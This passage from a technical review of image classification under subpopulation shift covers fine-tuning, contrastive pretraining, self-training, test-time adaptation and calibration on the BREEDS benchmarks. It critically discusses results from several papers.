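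For larger linear networks, Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning's error outside the training directions stays above a minimum throughout training. This minimum grows with the distance between the initial head and the best one, and falls as the pretrained features get worse. If the features are perfect, linear probing has no error under mild conditions, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some.

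### How well the theory fits real networks

Images of new breeds are not orthogonal to images of familiar ones, since all dogs share fur, muzzles and paws. The distortion in a real network should therefore be milder than in the example, and Kumar and colleagues' measurements suggest that it is. Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. The source features moved farther, as predicted, but the target features still moved 89% as far, whereas in the linear theory orthogonal directions do not move at all.

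Other measurements support the theory better. When fine-tuning started from the linear probe's head, the features moved only about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning, and target accuracy was 4.8 points higher. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 78.6% on Living-17 even when the learning rate and early stopping point were chosen for the best target accuracy, compared with 82.4% for linear probing with the best regularisation.

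Three other ways of limiting the distortion also helped on Living-17. Training the head with a learning rate ten times higher raised fine-tuning's target accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and penalising changes to the pretrained weights instead raised it to 80.0%. Freezing the pretrained network and training a second one beside it reached 81.0%, but this gave the lowest source accuracy of the adapted networks. None of the three matched linear probing on the target domain.

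Soon afterwards, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Beyond Separability* that preserving the features is not enough. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on unlabelled images from both domains, froze it, and compared several heads trained on the source domain. The table gives each head's accuracy on the target domain in percent.

| Head on the same frozen features | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
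| Linear probe | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| Class averages | 67.4 | 62.3 |
| Class averages with a correction | 72.0 | 65.1 |

The second head averages the features f(x) of all source images in superclass i to get a vector b_i, and assigns a new image to the superclass with the largest product f(x)ᵀb_i. This requires no optimisation. The third uses f(x)ᵀΣb_i instead, where Σ is the average of f(x)f(x)ᵀ over unlabelled images. This gives more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot, because those directions tend to carry more reliable information.

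Class averages were less accurate than the linear probe on the source domain but much more accurate on the target domain. So a linear probe can also fit the training subclasses too closely, even though it does not change the features. HaoChen and colleagues used no penalty on the size of the probe's weights, whereas Kumar and colleagues tuned one. A tuned penalty would probably have narrowed the 12.7-point gap on Living-17, so that gap may overstate the advantage of class averages.

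### How contrastive pretraining links related subclasses

Contrastive learning uses no labels, so it isn't obvious why it should place a bulldog closer to other dogs than to cats. *Connect, Not Collapse* attributes this to overlap between altered versions of different images. A random crop may keep as little as 8% of a photograph, perhaps only some fur or a tail, so a crop of a bulldog can look much like a crop of another breed. This overlap connects the two breeds.

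Consider an example from HaoChen and colleagues, in which the labelled source images show Brittany dogs and Persian cats and the unlabelled target images show bulldogs and tabby cats. Think of each group as a point in a network of links, where the strength of a link is the probability that two altered images from those groups could come from the same photograph. There are four strengths:

- ρ within a group, such as two Brittanys;
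- α for the same superclass in different domains, such as a Brittany and a bulldog;
- β for different superclasses in the same domain, such as a Brittany and a Persian;
- γ when both differ, such as a Brittany and a tabby.

In the order Brittany, Persian, bulldog, tabby, the strengths form this matrix:

```
ρ  β  α  γ
β  ρ  γ  α
α  γ  ρ  β
γ  α  β  ρ
```

In one version of contrastive learning, pretraining produces features that are the matrix's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Here, an eigenvector is a pattern of values over the four groups, and its eigenvalue measures how well the pattern agrees with the links. The last column uses invented strengths of ρ = 10, α = 3, β = 2 and γ = 1.

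| Pattern (Brittany, Persian, bulldog, tabby) | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | ρ + α + β + γ | 16 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | Dogs from cats | ρ + α − β − γ | 10 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Source from target | ρ + β − α − γ | 8 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | Brittanys and tabbies from the other two | ρ + γ − α − β | 6 |

A network with room for three features keeps the first three patterns. A classifier trained on Brittanys and Persians has to use the second feature, because the first and third each have the same value for both groups. The second feature also separates bulldogs from tabbies, so the classifier labels the new breeds correctly, even though another feature clearly distinguishes them from the old ones.

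If α and γ swap values, so that bulldogs share more with Persians than with Brittanys, the eigenvalues of the second and fourth patterns also swap. The network then drops the pattern that separates dogs from cats. The classifier has to rely on the fourth pattern and misclassifies every bulldog and tabby.

*Connect, Not Collapse* proves a version of this result for larger random networks of links. The proof requires ρ to be larger than α and β, and both of those to be larger than γ. The requirement that β exceed γ is hard to justify for BREEDS. It makes sense when the domains are photographs and sketches, because two images from the same domain share a style. But BREEDS assigns subclasses to domains at random, so there is no particular reason to expect a Brittany to look more like a Persian than like a tabby.

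Measurements on Living-17 support this. The researchers trained classifiers to tell altered images from two groups apart, and treated a higher error rate as a sign of a stronger link between the groups. The average error was 36.6% for the same superclass in different domains (α), 21.4% for different superclasses in the same domain (β), and 19.6% when both differed (γ). The estimate of α is therefore much higher than that of γ, while the estimate of β is only slightly higher.

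HaoChen and colleagues drop the requirement that two superclasses in the same domain resemble each other, so their theory suits BREEDS better. Their proof requires each new subclass to be linked more strongly to its own superclass in the source domain than to any other superclass there, which in the example means α > γ. Each group must also be well connected internally and only weakly linked to other groups.

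Their proof also shows that multiplying by the correction Σ is like taking another random step along the links. A bulldog with no direct link to any labelled Brittany may link to another bulldog that has one. Too many steps would spread over the whole network and erase the difference between superclasses, so the theory sets an upper limit on the number of steps.

The best evidence that these links matter comes from an experiment in *Connect, Not Collapse* that removed them. For four Living-17 superclasses, the experiment kept only the images that a classifier could most confidently assign to the source or target domain, which left out the images that do most to connect the two. Pretraining on the remaining images consistently gave lower target accuracy than pretraining on random subsets of the same size, by 4 to 16 points. The experiment used the four superclasses whose domains were easiest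 to tell apart, so the effect could be smaller for the other 13.

The theory also helps explain why pretraining on the source domain alone brought no improvement. If the pretraining images include no bulldogs, the network can't learn how bulldogs are linked to Brittanys. It then has to compute features for a breed it has never seen, which is the original problem of unseen subclasses. Contrastive pretraining is therefore a good way to use unlabelled images of new subclasses, but these results give little reason to expect it to help with subclasses that are also missing from the pretraining data.

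### Classification by name

CLIP can classify images without any training on the source domain, which is called zero-shot classification. Its image network and text network are trained to give an image and its caption similar features. To sort photographs into the Living-17 superclasses, a user writes a short text for each superclass, such as "a photo of a bear", and assigns each photograph to the superclass whose text has the most similar features.

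Superclass names can be poor descriptions of the images they cover. People who post a photograph of a parking meter rarely call it a timepiece, so CLIP's training data has few examples that link the two. One solution is to write prompts for the subclasses instead. The user lists "digital watch", "stopwatch" and "parking meter" under "timepiece", finds the best match among all the subclass names, and returns its superclass. This can work even for a superclass such as "dwelling", which includes palaces and yurts that look very different. It can also reproduce the benchmark's mistakes. Entity-30 puts "knee pad" under "footwear", so a list that does the same gives the answer that the benchmark counts as correct.

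If the list includes the held-out subclasses, however, the test becomes ordinary recognition of a known breed, followed by looking up its superclass. CLIP has already learned from web captions what a papillon looks like, and the list identifies a papillon as a dog. A stricter version would list only the source subclasses, so that to be classified correctly, a papillon would have to resemble "bloodhound" or "Pekinese" more than any subclass of another superclass. Even then, the captions would already have shaped the features that CLIP computes for papillons.

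Zero-shot CLIP has not trained on the source domain, so a difference in its accuracy between the source and target domains shows only that one set of subclasses is harder for it to recognise. This difference could be used to check the benchmark. If zero-shot accuracy were much lower on the target half of a random split, part of the gap for other models might arise because the target subclasses happened to be harder, not because they were new.

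A zero-shot classifier can also be a starting point for training. Kumar and colleagues suggest initializing the head with the features of the class texts and then fine-tuning the whole network. By their theory, this should limit distortion, as linear probing first does, because the head starts close to a good solution. They also cite concurrent work that averages the weights of a zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version to reduce the loss of accuracy under shift.

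The MoCo and CLIP networks in these experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Newer multimodal models train on even larger collections of web data. A high score on Living-17 would show that such a model can recognise bears and dogs, but not that it could recognise a kind of dog missing from its training data. To test that, researchers need either control over the pretraining images, as in the source-only experiment, or subclasses that did not exist when the images were collected, such as new product designs.

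## Adapting a model with images of the new subclasses

Developers who find that a classifier fails on a new breed of dog can often collect photographs of it. If they label many of the photographs, they can retrain the classifier as usual. With only a few labels, they have to guard against overfitting. If they label none, the new breed still counts as an unseen subclass, and training has to connect it to "dog" through its resemblance to familiar breeds.

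### Retraining the last layer with many labels

Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their source-trained networks, using labelled training images from the target domain. For a ResNet-50 on Living-17, this layer has about 35,000 of the network's 24 million weights, and the target domain supplies up to 44,200 images. The table gives target accuracy in percent. The "gap recovered" column shows how much of the original accuracy gap the retraining closed for the network with standard training.

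| Task | Before retraining | After retraining | Gap recovered | After retraining, with adversarial training (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% | 80.1 |
| Entity-30 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% | 78.9 |
| Living-17 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% | 87.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% | 78.8 |

The network's existing features were thus enough to close most of the gap, but networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained entirely on the target domain did better.

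The result doesn't show that the network had a general concept of a bear. Given enough labelled photographs, a new last layer can learn to classify both polar bears and brown bears as "bear" by using a different combination of features for each. This can work even if the two species share no feature that sloth bears also have.

The reported accuracies are also slightly too high because the researchers tried 13 learning rates for the last layer and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test images. On Living-17, picking the best of 13 equally good settings would add about 1.4 points by chance if their errors were independent. The actual increase is smaller because all 13 were tested on the same images. A 1.4-point increase is small compared with the 27.7-point gain from retraining, but it is about as large as the 1.3-point advantage of adversarial training.

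That advantage is doubtful for other reasons too. It is within the margin of error on Living-17, and any benefit seems to depend on the network. At ε = 0.5, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did better on all four tasks, but the adversarially trained ResNet-18 did worse on all four, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

Retraining also revealed differences that were not apparent from the original target accuracies. On Entity-13, a ResNet-18 trained on stylized images had a slightly higher target accuracy than one trained with Gaussian noise. After retraining, the model trained with noise was more accurate, at 70.4% compared with 65.9%. The order also reversed on Entity-30.

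### Tuning one block with a few labels

Few developers will have tens of thousands of labelled images of new subclasses. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, used 50 per superclass, which is 850 for Living-17 and 1,500 for Entity-30. Surgical fine-tuning updates one group of neighbouring layers and freezes the others. In a ResNet-50, that group can be any of the four blocks of convolutional layers or the last layer.

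The best part of the model to adapt depended on the kind of shift. For noisy or blurred images, it was the first block, which processes the raw pixels. For spurious correlations, as in Waterbirds, it was the last layer. For new subclasses, it was a block in between.

Lee and colleagues suggest retraining only the part of the network that the shift affects. A new breed of dog has the same kinds of edges and textures as the old breeds, so the early layers can stay as they are. The last layer can stay too, if the middle of the network learns to produce "dog" features for the new breed. To test this idea, they added noise to the weights of one block in a small network and then retrained different parts. With noise in the second of three blocks, accuracy was 92.6% after retraining that block, 91.9% after retraining everything, and 34.8% after retraining only the last layer.

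On the BREEDS tasks, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was small. The table shows target accuracy in percent, with the standard error over three runs in brackets.

| Procedure | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.7 (1.8) | 58.6 (1.1) |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 92.8 (0.7) | 79.3 (0.6) |
| Fine-tuning the best block | 93.2 (0.3) | 81.2 (0.6) |
| Automatic learning rates (Auto-RGN) | 93.5 (0.3) | 80.6 (1.2) |

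Most of the gain came from having labelled images at all. Tuning only the best block beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 points on Living-17, which is within the error, and by 1.9 points on Entity-30, which is probably a real difference, though three runs are too few to be sure. Finding the best block takes one training run per block, while Auto-RGN needs only one run in total. It gives higher learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights.

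These networks were pretrained on ImageNet data that included the held-out subclasses, which gave them an advantage. The researchers also chose the learning rate and the stopping point using additional labelled target images, so the method used more than 50 labels per superclass.

The choice of layers mattered much more when Lee and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with a CLIP vision transformer:

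| Part tuned | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layer | 72.6 |
| All layers | 77.3 |

Tuning the third block gained 20.5 points, and tuning the last layer only 7.0. This gap is weaker evidence for tuning the middle layers than it appears, because the starting model was unusually weak. Kumar and colleagues had reached 87.6% on Living-17 by linear probing a CLIP transformer of the same design on source images, without any target labels. Source training may have damaged the features of Lee and colleagues' transformer, in which case tuning the third block partly repaired them.

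A theorem in the same paper shows how updating fewer weights can help when labels are scarce. It applies to a two-layer linear network whose target data is half familiar inputs and half inputs in new directions. If the labelled sample is large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover the old ones, tuning only the first layer fits the new directions and leaves the old ones intact. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer, which worsens predictions for old directions that the sample missed. Kumar and colleagues described the same feature distortion, but with the roles of old and new data exchanged.

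### How labels can spread to unlabelled images

Without target labels, a method has to transfer label information from the source domain. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which this provably works.

1. Divide the data into matching groups. Each source group S_i has a partner T_i in the target domain with the same correct label y_i. For example, S_i might be poodles eating dog food and T_i Labradors eating meat. The method doesn't need to know the groups, but the proof requires that they exist.
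2. Train a "teacher" on the labelled source images. In every source group, it must give the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ. It may be wrong about every image in the target domain.
3. Define a set B(x) of altered versions of each image x, such as crops or small changes in colour. A classifier g is inconsistent on x if it gives some image in B(x) a different label from x. Its consistency error R(g) is the probability of this for an image drawn from an equal mixture of the two domains.
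4. Among all classifiers with R(g) ≤ μ, choose the one that agrees most often with the teacher on source images. The limit μ has to be large enough that a perfect classifier would satisfy it.

The proof also needs an expansion condition. Two images in the same pair of groups are neighbours if they share an altered version. Any set of images that makes up at most half of a pair must, together with its neighbours, either be at least c times as large as the original set, for some c > 1, or fill the whole pair. This rules out a pair in which no Labrador image has a poodle image as a neighbour.

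Suppose c = 1.5 and a classifier labels 40% of the poodle and Labrador images "cat" and the rest "dog". Some of the "cat" images are stable, meaning they keep that label under every alteration. Any image outside this stable set that shares an altered version with a stable image must be inconsistent, because the shared version is labelled "cat". The expansion condition requires at least half as many of these outside neighbours as stable images. At least 13% of the pair is therefore inconsistent. A classifier with a very low consistency error must instead give nearly all of the pair one label. The teacher's labels for the poodles make "dog" the best choice, so the Labradors are labelled "dog" too.

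The resulting bound on the target error is:

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) × 8rμ/γ

Here r is the largest ratio between a target group's share of the target domain and its partner's share of the source domain. The error is small if alterations rarely change the correct label, the teacher has a clear margin on source images, the groups are well connected, and no target group is much more common than its partner. The teacher's accuracy on the target domain does not appear in the bound.

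With c = 2, r = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 48μ. If alterations change a perfect classifier's answer for one image in a thousand, the target error is at most 4.8%. If they change it for more than one in 48, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. A random crop can easily remove the animal from a photograph, so real alterations may well be too crude for the guarantee to apply.

The expansion condition is also hard to check, and some BREEDS superclasses probably violate it. Crops plausibly connect one terrier to another, but they are much less likely to connect the knee pads in Entity-30 to clogs. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where a third set of unlabelled images provides the missing connections. Such connections may also explain why additional pretraining images helped on Living-17 in *Connect, Not Collapse*.

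### FixMatch on Entity-30

To test the idea, Cai and colleagues used FixMatch, an existing method for training with few labels. The network classifies a slightly altered version of each unlabelled target image. If its confidence is at least 95%, the predicted class becomes a pseudo-label, and the network is trained to predict the same class for a heavily altered version. The network also continues to train on labelled source images. FixMatch assigns labels to target images directly, which the theory doesn't require, but both rely on the network's predictions staying the same when an image is altered.

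They compared it with two methods that try to make the features of source and target images indistinguishable. DANN, for example, trains a second network to predict from the features whether an image is from the source or the target, and trains the feature extractor to prevent this. All the networks started from SwAV pretraining.

| Method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
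| Source training only | 91.9 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 |
| MDD | 92.7 | 64.0 |
| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 |

FixMatch raised target accuracy by 15.9 points and lowered accuracy on familiar subclasses by about one point. It likely outperformed DANN because matching the two domains as a whole, as DANN does, doesn't determine which groups match. The features of Labradors could end up beside those of Persian cats, and the second network would still be unable to distinguish the domains.

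The size of FixMatch's lead is less certain, because it trained for 30 more epochs than the other methods and the researchers tuned one of its settings while leaving DANN and MDD at their defaults. An extension that pushes the predicted class frequencies towards those in the labelled data accounts for 4.1 points of FixMatch's accuracy. This extension suits Entity-30, whose superclasses are about equally common in both domains, but it could reduce accuracy on datasets where class frequencies differ between domains.

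Two further details limit comparisons with other work. The SwAV network was pretrained without labels on all of ImageNet, including the target images. The source domain had 157,487 training images, more than the 156,000 available in the published split, so this is another version of Entity-30, like the one in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*.

### Self-training after contrastive pretraining

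*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* separates the effect of pretraining from that of pseudo-labels. The researchers trained networks from random weights, using only images from the source and target domains. They chose settings by source accuracy alone. They applied SwAV and FixMatch separately and then one after the other. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

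| Method | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 60.3 | 45.5 | 68.3 | 55.8 |
| Self-training (FixMatch) | 71.3 | 56.8 | 77.9 | 66.4 |
| Contrastive pretraining (SwAV) | 74.1 | 57.0 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| Pretraining, then self-training | 82.2 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 72.0 |

This is the best evidence that unlabelled images of new subclasses are worth collecting. Each method alone gained 8 to 14 points, and the combination gained 13 to 22. On Living-17 the combined method came within 4 points of last-layer retraining with full target labels, and on Entity-13 it scored 2.5 points higher, though the two studies used different test images. On Non-living-26 it scored 14 points lower, so labels remained much more valuable there.

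Adding self-training to pretraining helped mainly because of the subclass shift. In a control where labelled and unlabelled images came from the same domain and only a tenth of the labels were available, self-training added at most 1.4 points on the BREEDS tasks, compared with 5 to 8 points under the shift.

They explain this by separating the effect on the features from the effect on the last layer. To measure the quality of the features, they froze each network and trained a last layer on labelled target images. Contrastive pretraining raised the resulting accuracy by about 14 points on average over eight datasets, while self-training hardly changed it. Self-training mostly improved the accuracy of a last layer trained on source labels. Standard features therefore leave much room for improvement, even when the last layer is trained on target labels.

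The order matters because self-training can amplify mistakes. In the paper's simplified model, each input has an invariant feature, which predicts the label in both domains, and a spurious feature, which predicts it only in the source domain. Hanging ears are spurious if all the training dogs have them and the new dogs often don't. If the first classifier relies mostly on the invariant feature, most of its pseudo-labels are correct and are no longer correlated with hanging ears, so training on them removes the reliance on ears. A first classifier that relies mostly on ears produces pseudo-labels that repeat its error, and further training strengthens it.

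In the model, self-training approaches perfect accuracy if the starting classifier is on one side of a sharp threshold and falls to chance accuracy if it is on the other. Contrastive pretraining can move the starting classifier across the threshold by strengthening the invariant feature, even though it doesn't eliminate the spurious one. On the real BREEDS tasks, self-training improved on source training even without pretraining, so those classifiers seem to have started on the favourable side.

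### Changed class proportions

In the standard BREEDS tasks, every superclass is equally common in both domains. A deployed model may encounter new breeds and also many more dogs than cats. *RLSbench* combines the two changes by drawing new class proportions for the target data at several levels of severity.

Changes in class proportions are a serious problem for methods such as DANN, which match features across domains. Suppose half of the source images show dogs and half show cats, but only a tenth of the target images show dogs. If the features match perfectly across domains, a classifier that labels every source image correctly will label half of the target images "dog", so at least 40% of its target labels must be wrong. *RLSbench* found that most of the adaptation methods it tested on images, including FixMatch, performed worse than training on the source data alone when the proportions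 changed severely.

It pairs each method with two corrections. Re-sampling balances the source images by label and the target images by predicted label before each pass through the data. Re-weighting estimates the share p̂(j) of each class in the target domain and adjusts the classifier's probabilities f_j after training:

f′_j = p̂(j) f_j / Σ_k p̂(k) f_k

If a classifier gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "fox" and 0.4 for "wolf", but wolves seem to be three times as common as foxes, the corrected probability of "wolf" is 0.67.

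The estimate of p̂ relies on the errors the classifier makes on source images, and assumes that images within each class look the same in both domains. New subclasses break this assumption. If the classifier mistakes an unfamiliar kind of fox for a wolf, the estimated number of wolves may be too high, and re-weighting will then make the same mistake more likely.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over all the class proportions and the four target datasets for each task. Only two of the four datasets contain new subclasses, so the shift is harder, and adapting to it has a larger effect, than these averages show.

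| Method | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source training, unaltered images | 76.9 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 54.8 |
| Source training, altered images | 80.1 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with re-weighting | 80.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 64.5 |
| DANN | 78.3 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| FixMatch | 80.3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 |
| FixMatch, with both corrections | 82.4 | 71.2 | 71.9 | 64.8 |

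The largest improvement, between 3 and 9 points, came from flipping, cropping, partly covering and otherwise altering the source images, which required no target images. FixMatch with both corrections then beat re-weighted source training by only 0.3 to 2.0 points. Adaptation can therefore look much better than it is when images are altered for the adaptation method but not for the baseline.

Choosing when to stop training can also inflate results. *RLSbench* chose the stopping point by source accuracy, the only accuracy a developer can measure without target labels. Stopping at the best target accuracy would have added about 2 points on its image datasets, as much as FixMatch's largest gain over re-weighted source training.

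### Adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model as unlabelled images arrive, without retraining it on the source data. The simplest version, BN-adapt, uses the batch normalisation layers found in networks such as ResNet-50. These layers rescale each feature using its average and spread in the training data, and BN-adapt replaces those values with ones calculated from the target images. TENT also adjusts the scaling weights in these layers to make the model's predictions more confident.

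Neither method helped on the BREEDS tasks in *RLSbench*. Both were 0.5 to 2.1 points less accurate than source training with altered images. With both corrections applied, the two methods roughly matched re-weighted source training.

A plausible reason is that fog or a different camera changes the average and spread of many features in every image, and rescaling can undo much of that change. Rescaling has little to correct when a papillon is photographed with the same kind of camera as a bloodhound. If the target data contains mostly snakes, the averages also shift because of what the images show, and removing that shift discards useful information. TENT also pushes the model towards confident answers, but this adds no information about which superclass a new animal belongs to.

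Most research on these methods concerns other shifts. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the most widely studied setting as covering corruptions, sensor changes and differences in style. Good results on those shifts are weak evidence that a method will work on new subclasses.

Continuous adaptation can also fail badly on the shifts it was designed for. Lee and colleagues tested a method that makes a model's predictions more confident and consistent across altered versions of each incoming image. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, updating all layers and keeping every update reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%. Resetting the model after each image gave 47.8%, and keeping the updates but restricting them to the first block gave 49.0%.

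## Confidence and error estimates on unseen subclasses

An image classifier usually calculates a probability for each superclass and chooses the highest. That probability is its confidence. A wildlife survey might accept answers with at least 90% confidence and send the remaining photographs to a biologist. This works only if confidence falls when errors become more common. Su and colleagues found that accuracy falls a great deal on unseen subclasses while confidence falls much less, so the survey would accept many wrong answers.

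### Expected calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a classifier is from this. The calculation sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each difference by the share of images in the bin:

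ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs. On 80 of them its average confidence is 95% and it gets 68 right, an accuracy of 85%. On the other 20 its average confidence is 60% and it gets 13 right, an accuracy of 65%. The calibration error is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points

Over all 100 photographs, average confidence is 88% and accuracy is 81%. The difference is only 7 points because underconfidence in the small bin partly offsets overconfidence in the large one. ECE uses absolute values, so these errors can't cancel out. If confidence is too high in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy.

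A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One that guesses at random among 17 superclasses, with a confidence of 1/17 each time, is perfectly calibrated.

### Confidence on new subclasses

Su and colleagues measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. Confidence and ECE are in percentage points, with the source value followed by the target value.

| Task | Accuracy gap | Average confidence | Loss of confidence | ECE |
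|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 30.3 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 11.2 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 32.4 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 8.9 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 38.6 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 16.2 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNat-25 | 12.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 3.6 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

On Living-17, the network's accuracy fell 32.4 points on held-out subclasses, to about 57%, while its average confidence fell only 8.9 points, to 84%. On iNat-25, the error rate on familiar species was already more than half the target error rate, so new species account for only part of the target error.

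Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from source to target for all 22 combinations of network and dataset, by 5 to 28 points. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had the highest target ECE on all four datasets in the table. On Non-living-26, its average confidence was 76.0% and its accuracy was 30.3%.

The average also hides large differences between superclasses. On IN-25, the ResNet-50's ECE rose only from 1.4 to 2.2 for "dog", which has 117 training subclasses, but from 2.1 to 80.6 for "big cat", which has three. Since accuracy on new big cats was 5.3%, confidence must have averaged about 86%. Mislabelled tigers in the training data for "cat" could explain some of this, because they would train the network to answer "cat" confidently.

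Training on more subclasses reduced overconfidence, but not at every step. Su and colleagues varied the number of training subclasses per superclass while keeping the number of images fixed. Going from one subclass to two raised target accuracy by almost 10 points but barely changed target ECE, which went from 32.5 to 32.2, so confidence must have risen about as much as accuracy. With four subclasses, target ECE fell to 25.8.

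ECE can depend on the bin boundaries, and half of the target predictions on IN-25 fell into the top bin. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with about the same number of images in every bin, which changed the increases by at most 0.7 points. They also report that two measures without bins, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, got worse in all 22 cases. This is weaker support, because both get worse whenever accuracy falls, even if a model stays perfectly calibrated.

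### Comparison with corrupted images

Networks are often overconfident when test images differ from training images. To test whether new subclasses are a special case, Su and colleagues applied 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, to the source test images at five levels of severity. They compared how much confidence fell on the corrupted images and on new subclasses when accuracy fell by the same amount.

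For example, suppose blur lowers accuracy by 25 points at level 3 and 40 points at level 4. New subclasses on Living-17 lower accuracy by 32.4 points, about halfway between the two, so the researchers would take the midpoint of the confidences at those levels. They did this for every corruption that could match that loss and averaged the results.

| Task | Corruptions in the average | Confidence lost to corruption (points) | Confidence lost to new subclasses (points) |
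|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNat-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On every dataset, corruption lowered confidence more than unseen subclasses did for the same loss of accuracy. A plausible reason is that fog or noise weakens the evidence for every superclass, whereas a sharp photograph of an unseen animal can contain strong evidence for the wrong superclass, such as a lioness's catlike face.

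The model's confidence fell on new subclasses in all four datasets, on average by more than half as much as it fell under corruption, so Su and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the model is blind to new subclasses. Corrupted images also made the network overconfident, but less so than new subclasses did. The comparison covers only ResNet-50, and the iNat-25 figure is based on the three corruptions mild enough to match that dataset's small accuracy gap.

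### Recalibration

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for overconfidence. A network calculates a score z_j for each superclass and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. If "dog" scores 2 points more than the only other plausible class, its probability is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. "Dog" still scores highest, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose T using labelled images held out from training. Vector scaling is a more flexible version that adjusts each class separately.

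Su and colleagues fitted both methods on held-out images of the training subclasses. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE, first the source value and then the target value.

| Task | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 1.4 → 17.8 | 1.0 → 16.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 2.2 → 19.6 | 3.7 → 25.3 |
| Non-living-26 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 1.6 → 18.7 | 3.4 → 25.0 |
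| iNat-25 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 1.4 → 8.3 | 4.8 → 12.5 |

Temperature scaling is worth using because it reduced target ECE by 18% to 57%. But ECE on new subclasses was still between 8 and 20 points, compared with 1 or 2 points on familiar subclasses, so a developer who checked only the familiar ones might think the problem was solved.

Su and colleagues suggest that vector scaling does worse than temperature scaling because it overfits the training subclasses. That can't be the whole explanation, since vector scaling also did worse on new images of those same subclasses in three of the four datasets.

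Fitting a temperature on labelled target images reduced target ECE to between 2 and 5 points. The fitted temperature was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 when fitted on source images. The higher temperature raised source ECE to about 10 points because it made the network underconfident on familiar subclasses. A developer would have to apply it only to images from new subclasses, but wouldn't know which images those were.

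### Finding wrong answers

An overconfident model can still be useful if its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones, because a developer can then send the least confident answers to a person. Using confidence to tell wrong answers from right ones is called failure detection. A common measure of it is AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

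*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises research in this area for concentrating on images whose correct label lies outside the model's classes. Models also fail on images whose correct label is one of their classes, and in most applications developers can't assume only one kind of failure will occur. The paper's tests include a subclass shift on CIFAR-100, making it one of the few earlier studies to examine confidence on unseen subclasses.

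Su and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on all five of their datasets, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50s for the rest. The last column gives the average error rate as the model goes from answering only its most confident cases to answering all of them.

| Task | AUC, source | AUC, target | Average error rate, source → target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.733 | 3.1 → 36.3 |
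| IN-25 | 0.931 | 0.783 | 1.1 → 19.6 |
| Living-17 | 0.928 | 0.748 | 1.4 → 24.8 |
| Non-living-26 | 0.917 | 0.757 | 2.8 → 33.1 |
| iNat-25 | 0.895 | 0.846 | 5.8 → 13.6 |

Some of the increase in the last column is unavoidable, because the model makes more mistakes on the target domain. On Living-17, 43% of target answers are wrong, so even a perfect ranking would give an average error rate of about 11%, and a random ranking would give 43%. The actual figure is 24.8%, so ranking by confidence still helps, but much less than on familiar subclasses.

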